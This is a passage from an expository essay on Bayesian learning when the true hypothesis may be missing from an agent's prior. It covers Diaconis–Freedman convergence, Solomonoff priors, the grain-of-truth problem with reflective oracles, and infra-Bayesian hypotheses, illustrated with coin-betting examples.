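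This can have surprisingly strong consequences. Lin describes a 1998 theorem of Diaconis and Freedman about estimating an unknown curve from noisy data. The agent's prior is spread over step functions, which are flat except at a number of jumps. The simplest family has a single flat piece, the next has two, and the kth after that has 2ᵏ equal pieces. Step functions can approximate any curve in the problem as closely as we like. But if the agent's beliefs are to converge to the true curve, whatever it is, the prior probabilities of the more complex families must fall faster than 1/2ᵏ, and even faster than 1/k!. When k is 10, a family has 1,024 pieces, and 1/k! is about one in 3.6 million. (The theorem assumes that the prior is countably additive and covers each family fully.)

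Lin sees this as a justification of Ockham's razor, the principle of preferring simpler hypotheses. A prior could be coherent and still favour complexity. An evenly spread prior would give far too much probability to very complex curves, so it can prevent learning even though it appears open-minded.

Lin's approach still depends on the agent's background assumptions. If the agent requires convergence for every bias between 0 and 1, it must reject a prior that excludes biases above 0.5. But if it assumes from the start that the coin doesn't favour heads, the same prior is acceptable. The agent also can't require convergence in every conceivable case. Belot proves that for questions like whether a sequence repeats, every prior fails on some sequences, so an agent asking such a question must decide which failures to accept.

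### Priors over everything computable

An ambitious way to avoid leaving out the truth is to include every hypothesis whose predictions a computer could calculate. Ray Solomonoff proposed such a prior in the 1960s, and AIXI uses a version of it. Each computable hypothesis receives a prior probability of at least about 2⁻ᴸ, where L is the length in bits of its shortest program. If one of these hypotheses is true, the bound on log loss implies that the agent's total loss exceeds the truth's by at most about L × ln 2 nats. For a 1,000-bit program, the excess is at most about 693 nats, even over an infinite sequence.

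No program can compute the agent's forecasts, though. If one could, another could produce the earlier sequence, in which every digit is the one the agent considers less likely. The agent's total loss on that sequence grows without limit, but by the bound its total loss on any computable sequence is finite. Any prior that covers all computable sequences is therefore uncomputable, so in practice we can only approximate it.

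An unlucky choice of programming language can also produce a dogmatic prior like the one in the previous section, and the truth may not be computable.

### Agents that predict one another

A universal prior can leave out the truth in the fairly ordinary situation where an agent shares its world with another agent of the same kind. Neither agent is computable, so neither is among the hypotheses the other considers. Adding both agents to the hypotheses creates new agents with larger sets of hypotheses, and those sets leave out the new agents. Game theorists call this the grain-of-truth problem, and it makes Kalai and Lehrer's theorem about repeated games difficult to apply.

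In *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (2016), Jan Leike, Jessica Taylor and Benya Fallenstein solved a version of the problem. Their agents can consult a reflective oracle, an imaginary device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. The agents can ask whether a program outputs 1 with probability greater than a given number p. The oracle answers correctly unless the probability is exactly p, in which case it may answer at random.

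The oracle's random answers avoid a paradox. Suppose a program queries the oracle on whether its own probability of outputting 1 is greater than one half, then outputs 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no. Neither a definite yes nor a definite no can be correct. But if the oracle answers yes half the time, the program outputs 1 with probability exactly one half, and the oracle is allowed to answer randomly in that case.

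With such an oracle, the list of hypotheses can include every environment that a program could simulate with the oracle's help. The best strategies for Bayesian agents that use this list are also on it, so each agent can give the others' strategies a positive probability. Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein prove that agents that explore by Thompson sampling learn to play approximate Nash equilibria, even in an unknown computable environment. Ordinary Bayesian agents may still fail because they explore too little.

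Cole Wyeth, Marcus Hutter, Jan Leike and Jessica Taylor (2025) extended this work in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*. Their list contains all computable strategies and the best responses to every reasonable prior over the list. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can approximate it with answers that eventually stop changing, although there is generally no way to tell when they have. These results show that agents can consistently include one another in their priors. They are less useful for an agent whose opponent is uncomputable and doesn't reason this way.

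### Hypotheses that leave something open

The repairs so far try to add the true distribution to the agent's list. Infra-Bayesianism, a theory that Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel began to publish in 2020, instead uses sets of distributions, so that a hypothesis can describe part of the world and leave the rest open. The agent judges each course of action by its worst expected result across the distributions in the set.

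Suppose a coin's probability of heads changes from flip to flip in a way too complicated for the agent to model, but always stays between 0.55 and 0.9. Any hypothesis that gives the coin a fixed probability of heads is false, but the agent can adopt the true hypothesis that the probability always stays in that range. If someone offers an even bet of one dollar on heads, the agent's worst expected gain is 0.55 − 0.45 = 0.10 dollars, so it accepts. However the probability changes within the range, the agent will earn at least this much per flip on average.

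An agent with several hypotheses of this kind can learn which of them to rely on. Roughly, if one of its sets contains the truth and the agent can recover from its mistakes while it learns, it will eventually do about as well as that set guarantees. Having a set that contains the truth is a weaker requirement than having the exact truth as a hypothesis, and often a much more realistic one.

Such an agent is pessimistic, so it can miss good bets. If its set of possible chances of heads runs from 0.4 to 0.7, the worst expected result of an even one-dollar bet is a loss of 0.20 dollars on heads and 0.40 on tails, so it refuses both. If the chance of heads is always 0.6, it misses an average gain of 0.20 dollars per flip from betting on heads. A narrower set would let the agent act more boldly, but would also be more likely to leave out the truth.
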